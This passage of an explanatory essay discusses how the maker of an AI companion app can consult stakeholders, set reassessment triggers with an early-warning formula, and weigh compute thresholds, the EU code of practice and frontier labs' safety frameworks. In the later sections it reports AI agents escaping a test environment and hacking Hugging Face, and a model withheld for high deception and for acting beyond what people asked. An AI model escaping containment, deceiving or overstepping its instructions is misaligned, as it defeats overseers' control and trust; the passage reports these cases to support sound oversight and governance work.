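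In the first two weeks, the company's staff each list harms separately, and a language model suggests roles and harms they have missed. The company phones eight to ten people, including a current user, someone who gave up a companion, a relative, a helpline worker and a counsellor who sees teenagers, and pays each of them for an hour. A security specialist examines the storage in the same two weeks. On the last two days, the assessors merge the lists, pick out every harm that could be very severe, and record whom they failed to reach.

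A panel like this is enough to support a decision the company can easily reverse, such as a launch to a few thousand adults with the memory feature off, but not to justify selling to under-18s. The company should also start recruiting for the longer process on the first day. In the timing example, waiting until the quick panel finishes would lower the six-month average from 63% to 61%.

The longer process should take about three months. The company works through its full list of stakeholders and runs at least two panels with different kinds of experience, keeping them separate enough to compare their findings. It surveys the first users, holds longer interviews with people whose problems are rare or embarrassing, and has participants rate the short list. It keeps the last three weeks for decisions and written answers. If coverage stayed at 85%, shortening the process from four months to three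 would mean it beat the quick panel whenever the assessment stayed valid for more than nine months, down from about 12.

After that, the company keeps a standing panel of perhaps a dozen people, pays them a retainer and replaces a third of them each year so that they don't grow too comfortable with the company. They can comment on a new model within days because they have already been recruited. The company also needs a complaints channel for people who don't use the app. Every month someone should read the complaints and relevant online posts, and pass anything unfamiliar to the panel.

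A narrower panel is justified when people are likely to be hurt before a broader one could meet. If an AI companion app has started giving suicidal users dangerous advice, two engineers and a clinician should restrict it that afternoon and consult more widely afterwards. Even then, they should phone someone who knows the users well, such as a counsellor, because shutting the app down without warning could put some users at risk. The counsellor might suggest leaving the conversations readable and showing a helpline number.

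A rival's launch date is not an emergency that justifies leaving a decision to a narrow panel. Nor is a new model that the supplier announced months ago, since the company had time to prepare for it. A narrow panel should generally be able to restrict the product but not give it new powers, because the people left out may be the ones harmed if the panel is wrong. Its decisions should lapse after a set period, say 30 days, unless a broader panel has reviewed them. The exception is a restriction on a dangerous feature, which should stay in place until that review happens.

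## Setting the conditions for reassessment

Even a thorough assessment of the companion rests on assumptions, some of which will turn out to be wrong or stop being true. If the company only promises to keep the assessment under review, nobody in particular is responsible for noticing when this happens. The assessors should decide in advance what would count as a warning, who must act on it and how soon.

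### Assumptions, signs and actions

For each main conclusion, the assessors write down the assumption whose failure would do most to overturn it. They then choose an observable sign of that failure and specify what action to take, who is responsible and the deadline. This sign is a trigger, meaning a condition set in advance that requires a new assessment or a specified action when it is met. Triggers are similar to the signposts used in assumption-based planning, except that a signpost alone doesn't require anyone to act.

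Here are three invented entries for the companion:

| | Capability | Use | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The app can offer small purchases without staff to check them | A cap on session length is enough to limit dependence | The app can talk about medication if it never gives doses |
| Assumption | The model can't run a user's finances unaided | Very few users talk to it for hours every day | The block on doses works |
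| Sign | The model completes household finance tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 40 minutes | More than 5% of users average over three hours a day in any month | One credible report that the app gave a user a dose |
| Action | Recruit and train a team to check purchases | Stop new sign-ups; interview heavy users and their relatives; reassess the cap | Switch off all talk about medication; have a clinician review the block |
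| Owner | Head of product | Head of user research | Engineer on call, then the clinical adviser |
| Deadline | Start within two weeks; team working within eight months | Stop sign-ups within a week; reassess within six weeks | Switch off within 24 hours; review within two weeks |

The sign has to be precise, because people can argue for months about whether use has risen "significantly". It also has to detect the change people are worried about. In the first draft of the companion's register, the company would reassess when average daily use doubled. Suppose everyone talks to the app for an hour a day, and then 5% of users start talking for six hours. The average rises by only 25%, so the company wouldn't reassess, even though those are the users it was most worried about.

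Each owner needs the authority to carry out the action without asking permission, and a deputy to cover holidays. If the engineer on call has to persuade the head of sales first, they may miss the 24-hour deadline.

### How early the warning must come

The capability entry uses tasks that take 2 hours 40 minutes, although the company is worried about eight-hour tasks, such as reorganising someone's debts. The company needs the lower figure because recruiting and training the team takes eight months, and the model will keep improving in the meantime.

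Suppose the length of task that the model can complete doubles every *d* months, and the response takes *L* months. In *L* months the length doubles *L/d* times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*L/d*). To have *L* months left, the company must act when the measure is smaller than the level of concern by that factor:

trigger = level of concern × 2^(−*L/d*)

With *L* = 8 and *d* = 5, the trigger is 2^(−1.6), or 33% of the level of concern. If that level is eight-hour tasks, the trigger is tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes. With *d* = 3, the trigger is 16%, or about 1 hour 15 minutes.

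| Time needed to respond | Trigger if the measure doubles every 5 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 76% | 63% |
| 8 months | 33% | 16% |
| 12 months | 19% | 6% |

Most managers will think a trigger at 6% of the level of concern is absurdly early, and they may ignore it. Responding faster is often a better solution. If the company keeps a trained team on call through a contractor and can respond in two months, it can set the trigger at 63% or 76% instead.

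The response time also includes the gap between tests. If the company tests the model every three months, the measure could pass the trigger the day after a test, so *L* should be 11 instead of 8. That lowers the trigger to 22% for *d* = 5 and 8% for *d* = 3.

The doubling time can change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures. In November, AP (2026) reported an outside analysis that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. If the company sets its trigger at 33% and the doubling time then falls from five months to three, its warning time will fall from eight months to less than five. The company should re-estimate *d* at every review and use the shortest plausible value.

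*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic problem that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. A model that completes tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable, let alone twice as dangerous. The formula can still predict when the measure will reach a given number, but the company has to choose that number by working out what the app could do to someone at that level. The formula also doesn't suit percentage scores, because they can't keep doubling. For those, the company can draw its forecast as a curve and read off the value *L* months before it reaches the level of concern.

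### Jumps, faulty tests and the fixed date

The rule fails if capability jumps suddenly, as it did on AISI's hardest simulated network, because the measure can pass the trigger and the level of concern at the same time. The companion's maker has some protection if it controls when its users get a new model, because it can keep the old one running until it has tested the new one. This won't help if the supplier retires the old model at short notice, which is another reason to negotiate a long notice period.

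A test that understates the model's ability is harder to guard against. If the model can handle tasks twice as long as the test suggests, the warning comes one doubling time late. The company would then have three months left if *d* = 5, or five months if *d* = 3, instead of eight.

Tests can also run out of hard tasks. An Anthropic text that 53AI reposted quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. If reassessment were set to begin at 40 hours, such a test might never trigger it, however good the model became. A test that finds no failures also doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and in September OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to make this clear about its alignment tests.

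The company therefore also needs to hold reviews on fixed dates, say every six months, even if no trigger has been set off. At each review, someone should ask which assumptions have failed without setting off a trigger, whether each test still has tasks the model can't do, and what has changed that no entry mentions. Nobody should be able to postpone a review because the past six months were quiet, since a broken test may be the reason no trigger was set off.

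### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example for the companion | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Every six months | Works even if nobody foresaw the change | Can come months after the change |
| Capability test | The model completes longer finance tasks | Can come before any harm | Misses jumps; depends on a good test |
| Scale of use | The app reaches 50,000 users | The company already has the data | Doesn't show how the app affects anyone |
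| Incidents | A user reports receiving a dose | Responds to real harm | Comes after someone may have been hurt |
| Training compute | The supplier's next model uses ten times as many calculations | Available before the model is finished | Doesn't measure what the model can do |

Even if the product stays the same, the company should reassess it whenever the number of users grows tenfold, because a harm that affects one user in 10,000 each year would probably not appear in a first launch to 5,000 people.

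Incident triggers have to allow for people who don't report harm. If one harmed user in 20 complains, three complaints suggest about 60 cases. Slow harms such as lost friendships seldom appear in incident reports, so surveys are a better source of triggers for them.

Adding triggers also adds false alarms. If the company has 20 triggers and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, it will average one false alarm a month, and staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A small company could use one or two triggers for each main conclusion, plus the fixed date, and reassess at whichever comes first.

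### Why a compute trigger can miss capable models

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, so a reassessment trigger set at 10²⁶ would have missed them. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply there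 points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly nine times as many as a Claude model just under the 10²⁶ line would have used.

In summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover this incident because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

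A lower threshold would help for a while. But if better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every six months (an invented rate), they would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 20 months.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss tracks capability more closely than compute does, but it doesn't capture what a model gains in later stages. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including tests of the finished model.

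Regulators can still use compute to decide which models to examine first, as long as nobody treats a low figure as proof of safety. The companion's maker can hardly use it, because AI companies usually keep the number secret. About half of the notable models in the database that Our World in Data uses, including many of the newest, have no compute figure.

### What the EU's code of practice requires

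The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for signatories whose models pose systemic risk. Its chapter on safety and security, drafted in the hurried process described earlier, uses most of the five kinds of trigger.

Each signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and explain its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, which is sensible given how often forecasters have been wrong. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories have discussed combining their estimates into a forecast for the whole industry.

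Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case capabilities later improve, tests understate them or safeguards fail. They could use the early-warning formula to calculate part of that margin, though the code doesn't prescribe any formula.

Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model's abilities or uses change materially, if serious incidents undermine the explanation, or if new evidence suggests the tests were misleading. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must update the report before releasing the changed version. In other cases the deadline is only "within a reasonable amount of time", which is much weaker than a named date.

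The code also requires signatories to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities haven't changed. They must review their overall framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines for a first report, which run from when the signatory learns of its model's involvement:

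| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These duties fall on the company that supplies the companion's model, if it has signed. If a user dies after following the app's advice, the supplier may not find out until the companion's maker tells it, so the maker's own entry should require a call to the supplier that day.

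The rules on outside input are looser. Signatories must give independent evaluators access to their models after release, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one. The possible ways to gather information include interviews with laypeople, community consultations, web searches and expert panels. A company could apparently use only the last two and never speak to a user. It must also describe whether outsiders influence its decision to go ahead, but presumably they don't have to. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond what the industry was doing.

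### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, several developers have published frameworks that specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

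In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU code and California's law. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which is a good defence against faulty tests.

The framework offers much less protection against the companion's main risk, which is that thousands of people slowly lose touch with their friends. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory", and its examples are election interference and other influence campaigns. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident, and gradual isolation would not look like that. The companion's maker therefore has to set its own thresholds for this risk instead of relying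 on its supplier's.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. These would become triggers only if someone set a threshold for each and an action to take when it is reached. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

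OpenAI has already acted on an incident and on test results. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, under stricter requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a new alignment test that models must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use them.

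Later that month, safety tests led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

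OpenAI gave up a planned launch of its newest model, which is better evidence than any written policy. But one case can't show how often tests stop a release, since the public rarely hears about models that only just pass.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, with extra safeguards, even though it had reached the Critical level. It stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, and a trigger based only on compute or capability might have missed that. The companion's maker should likewise test how often a new model misleads users or acts without asking, and plan for what it will do if its supplier cancels a model that the next version of the app depends on.

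### When companies can move their own thresholds

Critics object that these triggers aren't binding, because the company that sets a threshold can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Some evidence supports this concern. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as Astra neared the Critical level. *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (Marchetti, 2026) mentions criticism that OpenAI had earlier dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework's risk categories.

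Companies can also interpret a situation differently without changing any rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted its safeguards were good enough to continue, and that days later OpenAI paused some of its work. Both companies were preparing to go public. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but argued that the company's process for making such decisions was breaking down.

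One reply is that companies should sometimes revise their thresholds. They wrote the early ones before anyone had seen the models they apply to, and a company that could never change a threshold couldn't correct its mistakes. A revision can also make the rules stricter. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin.

A written threshold also makes it visible when a company lowers its standards. Under the EU code, signatories must record how and why they changed their framework. They must give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it, but the public may see only a summary.

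Outside assessors can check whether the reasons are good, but so far only to a limited extent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that are starting to work inside the company. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

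A threshold that a company sets for itself is a weak promise, but it is still worth having if outsiders can see when the company changes it and can examine the evidence. At present, outsiders can see the changes more easily than they can examine the evidence.

The companion's maker can adopt a stricter rule for itself, under which it can tighten a trigger at any time but can't loosen one that has gone off until it has taken the required action and finished the reassessment. If the trigger has gone off because 6% of users are talking to the app for more than three hours a day, the head of product can't raise the limit to 10% that week. For any later change, the company should record the old level, the new one, the reason and who approved it, and send the record to its standing panel before the change takes effect.
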